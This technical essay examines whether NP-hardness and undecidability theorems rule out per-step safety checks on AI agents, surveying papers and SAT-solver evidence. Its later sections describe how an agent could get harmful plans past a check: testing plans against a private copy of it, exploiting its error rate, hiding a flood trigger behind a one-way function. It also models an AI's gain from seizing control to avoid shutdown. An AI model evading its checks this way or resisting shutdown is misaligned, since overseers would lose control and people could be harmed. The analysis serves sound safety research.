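ConsExplore, ConsExploit and ConsExploreDeo had all stabilized after about 100 decisions. ConsExploit was much faster than ConsExplore but reached only satisfactory consequences. ConsExploreDeo achieved the same consequences as ConsExplore with a twentieth of the computation.

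The agents need less computation because they look up an old answer instead of working it out again. The simulation was ideal for this because the same ten situations kept recurring and their consequences never changed. In an open environment, an agent would meet many situations for which it had no rule. The agents also learned by trying every action, including the worst ones, which Stenseke and Balkenius say is suitable only if no action has devastating consequences. An agent with an accurate internal model could explore within the model instead, but it would again need the computation to predict outcomes.

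Stenseke's broader survey, *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, covers consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and finds hard problems in all three. For consequentialism, it begins with an agent that can instantly look up the value of any outcome. Choosing the best of $n$ single actions takes $n$ look-ups. But the value of several actions together may differ from the sum of their separate values, so an agent that can combine 30 actions has about a billion combinations to compare. If the order also matters, four actions give 64 possible plans. Deontology becomes hard once an agent has to reason logically about general rules or anticipate what other agents will do. Virtue ethics becomes hard because learning is a hard computational problem.

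The count of a billion is unavoidable only if knowing the values of some combinations reveals nothing about the others. Real outcomes usually have more structure, just as routes through a city share streets. According to the survey, small problems also remain manageable, and many NP-hard problems have fast methods when one part of the input is small.

Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible concerns exact solutions. Stenseke focuses on these partly because the moral theories, read strictly, require the best action. The other reason is that anyone who accepts an approximate answer must say how far from the best it may be, and the acceptable distance could vary greatly between cases.

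## The NP-hardness objection, premise by premise

None of the hardness theorems for networks, plans and causes involves a deadline. To conclude from them that per-step checks can't work, a critic needs an argument like this one:

1. The design is safe only if it obtains the exact value of some property, such as the probability of harm, for every candidate action before every step.
2. Computing that property exactly is NP-hard.
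3. An NP-hard calculation cannot finish within one step.
4. So the agent must either stall or act unchecked.

### What each premise has to mean

Premise 1 is that a safety check needs the exact value. Suppose the designers of the water plant accept a flood risk of one in a million, and the true risk of opening valve 12 is three in a billion. A calculation that puts the risk below one in ten million is enough to approve opening it. So premise 1 holds only for designs that would fail without the exact value. Golden Handcuffs comes close, since its guarantee depends on correctly determining whether a value has fallen to −1. Winfield's consequence engine has no such requirement. Even when the exact value is provably hard to compute, showing that every useful estimate is also hard takes a separate proof, which researchers have found for some models but not for others.

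Premise 2 is about a family of inputs, since no single input is NP-hard. For example, whether it is safe to open valve 12 this morning has one answer, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives it instantly, even if nobody knows which program is right. The reductions show that, unless P equals NP, no fast method handles every network or every plan. This matters to a particular agent only if some of the models it builds in operation are as complex as those in the proofs.

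Premise 3 moves from how running time grows with problem size to how many seconds a check takes, and this is the step where the argument most often confuses "hard" with "impossible". The consequence engine has half a second per step. At a billion operations a second, a method that takes $2^n$ operations finishes in time if $n$ is 28 or less, but takes 18 minutes if $n$ is 40. The designers can't determine from NP-hardness alone which situation they are in. They would need to measure how large the agent's problems are and how the best available method performs on them.

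Even if the calculation sometimes runs out of time, the objection's conclusion is too strong. An agent that meets a hard case once in a thousand steps can still act on the other 999. At the hard step, it may have choices besides stalling and acting unchecked, such as taking a conservative default action, asking a person, or using whatever limit on the risk the unfinished calculation has established.

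The objection would rule out a design if the agent regularly met cases in which only the exact value is good enough, no method finds it in time, and no fallback is safe. But each of these conditions is a claim about a particular agent in a particular environment, and a complexity theorem alone can't establish any of them.

### The objection before the recent theorems

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described agents that think until it is too late in a 1984 essay, before the theorems that now support premise 2 were proved. He imagined a robot called R1 whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on it too. R1 knew this but hadn't worked out that pulling the wagon would also move the bomb. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of its actions before acting. The bomb goes off while R1D1 is working on a proof about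 how often the wagon's wheels will turn, having just proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The next robot, R2D1, can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is still working through thousands of irrelevant ones in order to ignore them.

Dennett was writing about the frame problem, which is how a reasoner can tell what an action changes without checking everything it leaves unchanged. Each of R1D1's proofs is easy. The robot fails because there are endlessly many of them and it has no sensible order for doing them, so a fast method for NP-hard problems wouldn't help. A per-step check uses its model only to predict whether harm occurs. A consequence engine with the bomb in its simulator could simulate pulling the wagon for ten seconds and check where the bomb ends up. The story does show that stalling can be as dangerous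 as acting, which is a problem for any design whose only fallback is to stop.

Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, tried to measure the work involved. Reynolds compared three ways of judging actions and found hedonism cheaper to compute than consequentialism and deontology, which came out equal. For the two expensive ones, the estimate is of the order of

$$m \times n^L,$$

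where $m$ is the number of agents, $n$ the number of actions open to them and $L$ the number of steps ahead. With three agents, 30 actions and ten steps, this is about $1.8 \times 10^{15}$, or 20 days at a billion evaluations a second.

This figure, like the count of routes across a city grid, measures the work of only one method, so it can't establish premise 2. It may also be too low for a search through every possibility. If each of the three agents can choose freely at every step, there are $30^{30}$ joint futures, or about $2 \times 10^{44}$.

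In a 2014 paper on the limits of machine ethics, Miles Brundage argued that machine ethics can't guarantee ethical behaviour, partly because agents have limited computing power, and partly because of the nature of ethics and the complexity of the world. He also accepted that it might make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations. Someone who holds both views has no reason to reject per-step checks unless they think only a guarantee is worth having.

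In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) takes that position for the most powerful systems. He argues that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe, and that where human extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety." If he is right, premise 1 becomes much more plausible.

Yampolskiy says that he studies the worst case, as complexity theorists do, but he means the most dangerous kind of machine, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, rather than the input that takes an algorithm longest. A method that could control that machine could presumably control simpler ones, but failing to control it wouldn't show that simpler agents can't be controlled. Yampolskiy grants that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and he leaves the easy and average cases to future work.

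He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of the word "impossible". People may mean that they have a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or only that they can't see any way to do the thing. An NP-hardness proof is about speed and depends on P and NP being different, so it establishes neither kind of impossibility.

### Checking a whole system and checking one action

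The recent theorems are much stronger than a count of plans. However, most of them are about certifying, before deployment, that a system will behave safely on every possible input, which is a different task from the one a per-step check performs.

#### Yao's theorem

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) proved that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a policy is safe on all $2^m$ of its possible $m$-bit inputs. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others. The policy is safe on every input exactly when the formula is true under every assignment, and deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem.

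Yao shows that the problem belongs to coNP by noting that a single bad input proves a policy unsafe, and that running the policy on that input confirms this quickly. A per-step check in Yao's setting only has to do this quick step, because the agent has received one input and the check looks at the one action the policy produces. The proof therefore relies on the per-step question being easy, which it is because every output in the proof already counts as safe or unsafe. If the check has to predict what an action will lead to, the question becomes hard again, but that follows from results such as Cooper's about Bayesian networks, not from Yao's theorem.

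Yao extends the theorem to checks that tolerate some error, if the tolerated share of inputs is below $2^{-m}$. One bad input among $2^m$ exceeds that share, so this tolerance allows no bad inputs. Yao then argues that high-stakes uses need error rates of about $10^{-9}$, and that checking to this rate is intractable for any sufficiently complex system.

A tolerance of $10^{-9}$ is below $2^{-m}$ only if the input length $m$ is at most 29 bits. A computer that tests a billion inputs a second can check all 540 million or so 29-bit inputs in about half a second. For longer inputs, the theorem does not cover this tolerance. Deciding exactly whether the error rate is above $10^{-9}$ is still hard, for the same reason that threshold questions about Bayesian networks are hard. But about 3 billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below $10^{-9}$.

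Yao's case for such a low error rate is more persuasive. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a second and errs once in a billion decisions would fail about every 11.6 days. This argument is probably the best support for premise 1 in the recent literature, although it supports requiring very small errors rather than exact values.

Yao also defends worst-case analysis, arguing that a capable system with bad goals will search for the rare inputs on which safety fails, so good average behaviour gives little assurance of safety. This is a good reason to distrust random tests, but it is a weaker objection to a per-step check, which examines the rare input when it arrives. A clever agent could still defeat the check by finding actions that the check misjudges or can't judge in time.

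#### Agarwal's three requirements

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier can meet three requirements over an open-ended range of inputs: never certify a misaligned system, never reject an aligned one, and always finish in polynomial time. Verifiers exist that meet any two. One reason is computational. For feedforward neural networks, which pass their input through a fixed series of layers, verifying even simple properties over a whole region of inputs is NP-complete. For systems that can carry out any computation, it is undecidable, though Agarwal notes that this result doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision.

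The other reason is that a verifier can run only a limited number of tests. Agarwal's example is a program that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if it exceeds a cut-off $\theta$. The program counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. A tester who tries the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets identical answers from a program with $\theta = 0.04$, which is aligned, and one with $\theta = 0.06$, which isn't. But anyone who can inspect the program can read $\theta$ and check whether it is at most 0.05. This part of the argument therefore applies only to verifiers that test a system from the outside.

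Agarwal also trained a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to keep its output at 0.5 or more throughout a square region. A fast verification method could certify this property for up to 49% of the region, but returned no verdict for 64% or more. This shows that the method is weak, but it doesn't show that NP-hardness is the obstacle, because the network is small enough to check exactly. Its 32 units divide the plane along 32 lines into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear within each piece, so its lowest value must lie at a corner of one of them. A laptop could check all the corners in well under a second.

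A per-step check needs far less from a network than Agarwal's verifier does. It gets the action to be judged from one forward pass on the input the network actually received.

#### Results about single items

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Yao and Agarwal to support the view that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use. This position paper from November has no theorem of its own. Großmann says that the worst-case results it cites don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

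Großmann also reports a result that applies more directly to per-step checks. Sarah Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient input filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and identified settings in which filtering outputs is also intractable. A filter judges one prompt or output at a time, as a per-step check judges one action. If no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, efficient approximate filters fail too, whereas NP-hardness alone leaves open the possibility that they are useful. However, the researchers built these models for the purpose, and it remains to be shown how closely ordinary agents resemble them.

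Another recent result concerns whether an AI system has understood its own rules. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, considers rules whose ambiguous terms each have two possible meanings, and asks whether any choice of meanings satisfies a set of constraints. Young proved this problem NP-complete by a reduction from 3-SAT, with terms as variables and constraints as clauses. Young concludes that any practical system that makes such judgements quickly must use heuristics, which leaves some cases unverified.

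This is nearly the NP-hardness objection, including the unjustified step in premise 3. A rulebook with 20 ambiguous terms has about a million possible readings. A computer can check them all in a fraction of a second, without using heuristics or leaving any case unverified. Young's conclusion would follow for rulebooks with hundreds of ambiguous terms if they were also as tangled as the formulas in the reduction. Young asks whether limits on an agent's states or actions could make the problem tractable, and proposes physical limits on an agent's speed, force and reach as a backstop.

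The theorems, including those from the earlier discussions of prediction and of known plans, differ in scope as follows:

| Question | Scope | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is this policy safe on every possible input? | Whole system | coNP-complete |
| Does this feedforward network have a given property throughout a region of inputs? | Whole system | NP-complete |
| Do these ambiguous rules have a consistent reading? | One set of rules | NP-complete |
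| How likely is harm after this action, in a Bayesian network? | One action | NP-hard |
| Does this plan do harm that the agent could have avoided by skipping some of its actions? | One plan | coNP-complete |
| Does this policy give an output marked "unsafe" on this input? | One input | Polynomial time |

Only the results about one action or one plan can serve directly as premise 2. The whole-system results would matter to designers who wanted to prove in advance that their agent needs no check.

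Finding an optimal policy and checking a stated property of a known agent are separate problems, and either can be the harder one. Critics sometimes use a theorem about the first to support a claim about the second. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks when an AI system would gain by seizing control from the people who might shut it down. Saklakov cites proofs that finding an optimal policy is hard, and suggests that verifying a system's incentives might be at least as hard.

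In Saklakov's own model, the incentive is a short formula. The agent earns a reward $r$ per step, discounts later rewards by $\gamma$, faces a probability $p$ of shutdown at each step, and pays a one-off cost $C$ if it seizes control. Its gain from doing so is

$$\Delta = \left(-C + \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}\right) - \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$, this comes to about $48.75r - C$, so the agent gains from seizing control if it gives up less than about 49 steps' worth of reward to do so. Checking this takes only simple arithmetic. Real agents are far more complicated, but showing that their incentives are hard to verify would require a proof about the difficulty of verification itself.

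### The stronger claim of undecidability

In a stronger version of premise 2, the property is undecidable, so even a proof that P equals NP would not help. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made this claim in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), and their proof had already appeared in a 2016 version of the paper.

Suppose some procedure could always decide whether running a program on a given input will harm people. Take any program $T$ and input $I$, and write a program called HaltHarm that runs $T$ on $I$ and then carries out an action that harms people. Running $T$ harms nobody, because it only computes, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if $T$ halts on $I$. Applying the procedure to HaltHarm would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible.

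The proof correctly shows that any such procedure must fail on some programs, but those may not be programs that people want to use. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence can't be restricted this way because it must be able to run any program and take the state of the world as its input.

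Being able to run any program isn't enough to make harm undecidable, however. HaltHarm is dangerous because its author ended it with a harmful action that depends on whether $T$ halts. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence, too, has at least one operation that harms people. An agent could simulate any program and still be provably harmless if its design never let the result trigger such an operation.

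HaltHarm is also an easy case for a per-step check. The agent runs $T$ one instruction at a time, and each instruction is harmless. If $T$ halts, the next candidate action is the harmful one, and a check that recognises it can reject it without having predicted that $T$ would halt.

This works only as long as the agent can still be stopped. Suppose the water-plant agent wants to start a machine that will run $T$ and flood the basement when $T$ halts, and that nobody can switch the machine off. The check must then decide whether $T$ halts before $T$ has run, which is the halting problem. The check can still reject any action that starts an unstoppable process it can't predict. This would sometimes be a false alarm, because $T$ might never halt. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking the machine when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it to act otherwise, so their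 theorem rules out a check that avoids both false alarms and missed harm, but not one that accepts false alarms to avoid missed harm.

The claim has tended to get stronger as people repeat it. According to the 2016 version, containment would require simulations that are "theoretically (and practically) infeasible". The abstract of the published *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* changed "infeasible" to "impossible", although the theorem concerns only theory. The Max Planck Society's press article, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, turned a result about deciding, for every program, whether it will cause harm into a prediction about control. Großmann describes the theorem as being about deciding at run time whether an action will cause harm, but it concerns a program's entire run, with no time limit. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021),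 from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, was an early attempt to narrow the claim, arguing that the theorem doesn't rule out practical work on the safety of future systems.

#### Machines that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues gave a more technical reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains the reasoning. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is aligned, but designers don't have to build arbitrary programs. If a system always halts and every input is $L$ bits long, its alignment is decidable, because a computer can in principle run it on all $2^L$ inputs and judge each output.

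Melo and colleagues admit that testing every possible input may be intractable. There are about $10^{301}$ possible texts of 125 characters at eight bits each. They suggest that designers keep the number of possible inputs nearer to $2^{80}$ than to $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, but even $2^{80}$ tests would take 38 million years at a billion tests per second.

Melo and colleagues also propose a per-step check as an alternative that needs much less computation. A judge function assesses each output as the system produces it, and if it rejects the output, the system returns a harmless substitute. A million outputs need a million judgements, however many inputs the system might have received. They say that the main difficulty in practice would be defining the judge function. The function may also be slow. If it has to calculate the exact probability of harm from a compact model, each judgement is an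 NP-hard problem, and the original objection applies again.

An agent that calls a language model in a loop might never halt, even if each call halts. Melo and colleagues would therefore force the agent to reach a final state after a limited number of steps. Their filter doesn't need the agent to halt if it can judge each action in bounded time by looking a bounded distance ahead. An agent running a water plant could then operate for decades, as long as every proposal and every judgement finishes.

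#### Finite systems can still be hard

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (June 2026) responds directly to Melo and colleagues, accepting that safety is decidable for any one fixed, finite system because an exhaustive search will settle it. But the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case over possible safety specifications. Deciding whether a specification holds for every possible finite system is again undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

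The PSPACE-hardness result shows that a finite problem can still be unmanageable, and it is a good objection to verifying a system on all its inputs. It doesn't defeat the filter, which doesn't involve verifying the system on all inputs. The undecidability result rules out a single verifier for all possible machines, but the designers of one agent don't need one, because they only have to check that machine or a few versions of it.

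Gumbau Mezquita illustrates the difficulty with chess on an ordinary board. The game is finite, but its roughly $10^{44}$ positions are too many to search. He then claims that finding an efficient supervising algorithm for this game is equivalent to settling whether P equals PSPACE. This confuses one problem with a family of problems, because the hardness proofs for chess concern $N \times N$ boards of every size. The $8 \times 8$ game is a single finite problem, so an efficient way to play it perfectly would not settle whether P equals PSPACE.

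The theorem also concludes more than its assumption supports. It states that if P and PSPACE are different, some specifications cannot be verified in less than exponential time. But the assumption rules out only polynomial time, and many running times lie between polynomial and exponential.

Another theorem in the paper poses a harder problem for per-step checks. It shows that for many ways an agent might rewrite its own program, no algorithm can always decide whether a safety property will survive the next change. An exact check would have to decide this, because each rewrite is a candidate action. A cautious check could allow only the rewrites it can prove harmless, but it would then block some useful ones. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that designers can contain such systems, but argues that every method of containment gives up the agent's freedom to change itself, a time limit on verification,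 or an exact guarantee.

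## Hard problems in general and the cases an agent meets

At each step, an agent has to check one particular case, such as whether a ten-step plan for the water plant can flood the basement. An NP-hardness proof doesn't establish the size at which a problem becomes slow to solve, so a method could settle every plant with up to 500 valves in a millisecond and still take exponential time in general. Premise 3 of the objection, that an NP-hard calculation cannot finish within a step, therefore has to be tested partly by experiment. Computer scientists have held competitions on Boolean satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem, since 1992.

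### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. To use one as a safety check, an engineer writes the plant's rules as a formula, with one variable for each valve at each moment and one for each action at each step. A solution to the formula is a plan that floods the basement. With 100 valves, 200 actions and ten steps, there are about $10^{23}$ possible plans, but the formula has only about 3,100 variables.

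Most modern solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning:

1. Guess a value for some variable.
2. Work out what the guess forces. If only one alternative in a clause can still hold, it must hold.
3. If this leads to a contradiction, trace which guesses caused it and add a clause that forbids that combination.
4. Undo guesses until the new clause forces something, then carry on.

Suppose the formula contains (not $x_1$ or $x_2$), (not $x_1$ or $x_3$) and (not $x_2$ or not $x_3$). If the solver guesses that $x_1$ is true, the first two clauses force $x_2$ and $x_3$ to be true, which violates the last clause. The solver then adds the clause "not $x_1$", which rules out half of all assignments. In a formula with 100 variables, even a learned clause with three alternatives rules out an eighth of the assignments, more than $10^{29}$.

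*Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) reports that such solvers routinely handle formulas from hardware verification, software analysis and planning, often with millions of variables. Much of the progress has come from better software. Armin Biere, who develops several leading solvers, ran past competition winners on the formulas from the 2022 competition, using the same machines for all of them. A winner from 2016 solved 237 formulas, and one from 2021 solved 284.

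*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best sequential solver solved 327 of 400 formulas within 5,000 seconds each, and the best parallel solver solved 337 within 1,000 seconds each. The 2026 rules called for 300 to 600 formulas (SAT Competition, *Competition Tracks*). That year's sequential winner solved 276, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes. The group's parallel solver, Mallob, solved 300 within 1,000 seconds on 32 cores and 301 within 200 seconds on 800 cores, so it solved one more formula with five times as much total computing time.

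*Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mallob simplifies a formula before its main search by passing it through a series of programs, one of which looks for symmetries. If ten of the plant's valves are interchangeable, for example, only the number of open ones matters, which leaves 11 cases instead of 1,024.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that NP-hard problems are hopeless, but they don't show that a check would finish in time. The 5,000-second limit is 10,000 times as long as a step of Winfield's consequence engine. Solvers also fail on some formulas. *SAT-ACT* (2026) ran two versions of a leading solver on the 1,200 competition formulas from 2023 to 2025, and 411 were solved by neither. The organisers look for challenging formulas, so this share is probably higher than in everyday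 engineering. Finally, a solver determines whether harm is possible, while most checks require its probability.

### Where random formulas become hard

Random formulas give a clearer picture of where the hard cases are. To make a random 3-SAT formula, one picks three variables at random for each clause and puts "not" in front of each with probability 1/2. Every clause rules out an eighth of the assignments, so a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses has on average

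$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m$$

solutions. For 100 variables and 300 clauses this is about 5 trillion, and for 520 clauses it is slightly less than one. Formulas with many more than 5.2 clauses per variable therefore almost never have a solution. The change from nearly always solvable to nearly always unsolvable actually comes earlier, at about 4.26 clauses per variable, because a few formulas with an enormous number of solutions pull up the average.

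The difficulty peaks at about the same ratio. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) counted the guesses a standard solver made on random formulas with 75 variables. The median was low when there were few clauses, peaked near 4.26 clauses per variable and then fell. With few clauses, the solver soon finds one of the many solutions, and with a great many, almost any guess soon leads to a contradiction. Near 4.26, a formula has few solutions or none, and the solver may make many more guesses before it discovers that an earlier one was wrong.

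The evidence for the sudden change is partly experimental. For 3-SAT, the proofs cited in *The Satisfiability Threshold for Non-Uniform Random 2-SAT* (2019) show only that the critical ratio lies between 3.52 and 4.4898, but Ding, Sly and Sun have proved its exact value for formulas with long enough clauses.

A random formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses, the size used earlier to illustrate the reductions, has a clause-to-variable ratio of 3 and is easy to solve. But a check that computes a probability has to count solutions, and counting is hardest at a different ratio. *Phase Transitions in Knowledge Compilation* (2011) cites two older counting algorithms that were slowest at ratios of 1.2 and 1.5, where finding a single solution is trivial. So a formula that a solver finishes at once can still be hard for such a check.

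A plant's rules are not a random formula, though, and Singh and colleagues say that the ratio of clauses to variables is little help in predicting how hard industrial formulas are. Researchers have proposed other explanations for why solvers do so well on them, including that industrial formulas fall into loosely connected clusters. But Mull, Fremont and Seshia proved in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) that solving formulas with this structure is still NP-hard.

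Singh and colleagues suggest that some formulas allow a proof that works through them one part at a time and carries only a short summary forward. They show that certain formulas about computer arithmetic have this property, and that an idealised solver that guesses correctly can then find a short proof. They also say that after decades of research, no known property both describes real formulas and guarantees that solvers will be fast. Designers of a check can't yet predict from a plant's rules how long a solver will take. They have to test it, and their results hold only for cases like the ones they tested.

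### Treewidth

For some models, exact calculation is guaranteed to be fast. Parameterised complexity measures running time by the size of the input and by a second number, the parameter, which describes the input's structure. If running time is exponential in the parameter but only linear in the size, large inputs are easy as long as the parameter is small. For exact calculation in a Bayesian network, the most useful parameter is treewidth, which measures how far the network is from being a tree.

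To find the treewidth, link each variable to its parents, link those parents to one another, and ignore the directions of the arrows. Then arrange overlapping groups of variables in a tree so that

- every variable belongs to at least one group,
- every linked pair appears together in at least one group, and
- the groups that contain any given variable form one connected piece of the tree.

The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement.

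Suppose a pipe has 1,000 sections. The first leaks with probability 0.01, and every other section leaks with probability 0.5 if the one before it leaks and 0.01 if it doesn't. The groups are sections 1 and 2, sections 2 and 3, and so on, so the treewidth is 1. The probability that section 2 leaks is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0149. A computer can use that number to calculate the probability for section 3, about 0.0173, without going back to section 1. After 999 such steps, it has the exact probability for the last section, which is about 0.0196.

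This method is called variable elimination, and it works on any network. It removes one variable at a time and stores a table that summarises that variable's effect on the ones still linked to it. As *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* (2023) sets out, for $n$ variables with $\ell$ possible values each and an arrangement of width $w$, the running time is of the order of

$$n \times \ell^{\,w}.$$

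The table compares the pipe with a network of 50 yes-or-no variables that has so many dependencies that its treewidth is 40. The times ignore constant factors and assume a billion steps a second.

| Network | Complete outcomes | Treewidth | $n \times 2^w$ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 1,000 variables | about $10^{301}$ | 1 | 2,000 | 2 microseconds |
| Dense network of 50 variables | about $10^{15}$ | 40 | $5.5 \times 10^{13}$ | 15 hours |

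The smaller network is much harder. *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) concludes that the number of variables is not the limiting factor and suggests checking the treewidth before giving up on an exact answer. Finding the best arrangement can itself be hard. A fast method exists for small treewidths, but for a network of treewidth 5 it guarantees only an arrangement of width 21, which makes the calculation up to 65,000 times longer.

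Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that, if the exponential-time hypothesis holds, no exact algorithm for arbitrary networks can be fast unless the treewidth is small. The guarantee for networks with a small treewidth doesn't depend on that hypothesis.

How much this helps an agent depends on how far ahead the check looks. A ten-step forecast needs a copy of every variable for each step. Two valves that don't interact now may both affect the same tank three steps later, and through it each other. The treewidth can therefore climb towards the number of variables in a single step, which is far too large for the plant with 100 valves. However, Singh and colleagues mention formulas from bounded model checking, which ask whether a system can reach a bad state within a fixed number of steps. These typically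 have a large treewidth, yet clause-learning solvers solve them easily.

### When something selects the inputs

All this evidence concerns formulas that engineers or random generators produced. An agent's plans instead come from its search for plans that score well and pass the check.

Suppose the agent considers 100,000 plans, half of them harmful, and the check wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000. About five harmful plans get through. If harmful shortcuts score higher than honest work, the agent will pick one of those five nearly every time, although the check was right about 99.99% of the harmful plans. The agent doesn't need to intend harm or know that the check made a mistake. Großmann cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues that found a related effect in training, where optimising harder for an imperfect measure of success first improved the true results and then made them worse.

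Running out of time can have the same effect. If the check lets a plan through whenever the calculation doesn't finish, plans that are hard to check go through unchecked, and an agent that tries enough plans will find them.

There are theorems about how easily someone can find a solver's weak points. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case, Then It Is Easy*, proved that if P ≠ NP, a fast procedure can take any fast program that tries to decide satisfiability and produce at most three formulas, at least one of which the program gets wrong. (This works for infinitely many formula lengths, though not necessarily for all.)

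The method finds a formula that a solver gets wrong by running the solver on a statement about its own errors. The solver outputs a solution whenever it answers yes, so it can err only by answering no. The statement is "some formula of length $n$ has a solution that this solver misses." Whenever it is true, the formula and its solution are a short proof of it, so the statement can itself be written as a formula and given to the solver. If the statement is true, either the solver answers no and is wrong about this new formula, or it answers yes and its output contains a formula of length $n$ that it gets wrong.

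So if P ≠ NP, every fast method is wrong more than one-sixth of the time on at least one source of inputs that a fast program could generate. A check may do very well on one source of plans, such as last year's tests, and badly on another. An agent that keeps learning becomes a new source each time its way of planning changes.

#### Hard cases made to order

Cryptography depends on producing hard cases deliberately and with little computation. An ordinary computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but nobody has published a fast way for it to recover them from the product.

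An agent could use the same idea in a plan. Suppose it proposes to install a new valve controller that floods the basement if someone enters a certain 100-digit code. The controller stores only a scrambled, 200-digit version of the code. Most 200-digit numbers are not the scrambled version of any code, so the check can't assume that a working code exists, and it might have to try $10^{100}$ codes to find out. The agent knows the answer because it chose the code before scrambling it.

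This assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. That is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, given what is known, and the agent would have different opportunities in each.

| World | What is true there | What a scheming agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | NP problems are easy even in the worst case | Hide nothing of this kind |
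| Heuristica | They are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Defeat a good check only if the check has much less computing time |
| Pessiland | They are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | Quickly make plans that it knows can do harm, without knowing how to trigger the harm |
| Minicrypt and Cryptomania | One-way functions exist, and in Cryptomania so does public-key encryption | Quickly make harmful plans and know how to trigger them |

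The entry for Pessiland follows from a result that Pass and Venkitasubramaniam review. If NP problems are hard on average, a fast program can generate questions whose answer is always yes, but no fast program can find the proofs.

Everyday encryption relies on the assumption that we live in one of the last two worlds. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses assumptions of this kind to prove the result mentioned earlier, that some language models defeat every efficient filter. The result covers filters outside the model. A per-step check that can read the agent's internal model has more information, but it still can't reverse a one-way function.

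### The parity argument

One reply is that the agent is a computer program too, so the same theorems limit it. If working out that a plan does harm takes a billion years, the agent can't work it out either, so the harm can't be its reason for choosing the plan. According to this parity argument, an agent can exploit only the weaknesses it can find, and a check with as much computing power should be able to find them too.

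*Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions* (Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan, 2009) improves on the procedure of Gutfreund and colleagues. The improved procedure produces a formula that a given solver gets wrong, along with the solution the solver missed. For an agent, the equivalent would be a harmful plan that its check misses, along with the knowledge of how the plan does harm. But the procedure runs the solver as one of its steps, so it may need more time than the solver does. An agent with less computing time than its check couldn't use it.

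In practice the agent may well have more time than the check. It can spend a night on a plan that the check must judge in half a second. If the agent can run a copy of the check, it can also test a million plans in private and propose only one that passes, without needing to understand why it passes.

Even equal computing power wouldn't be enough, because the agent and the check have different problems to solve. The agent needs only one plan that works, and it can choose which problems to work on and drop any that prove too hard. The check has to judge whatever plan the agent proposes. To approve the new valve controller, the check must establish that none of the $10^{100}$ codes floods the basement, while the agent needs to know only one code that does.

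This is the difference between NP and coNP. A code that makes the controller flood the basement is a short proof that flooding is possible, but there is in general no short proof that no code does this, unless NP and coNP are the same class, which most researchers doubt. For example, people see at once that 11 pumps can't each have their own power socket if there are only ten sockets, but a solver that relies on clause learning alone needs a proof whose length grows exponentially with the number of pumps. Mallob's search for symmetries is one way to avoid such long proofs.

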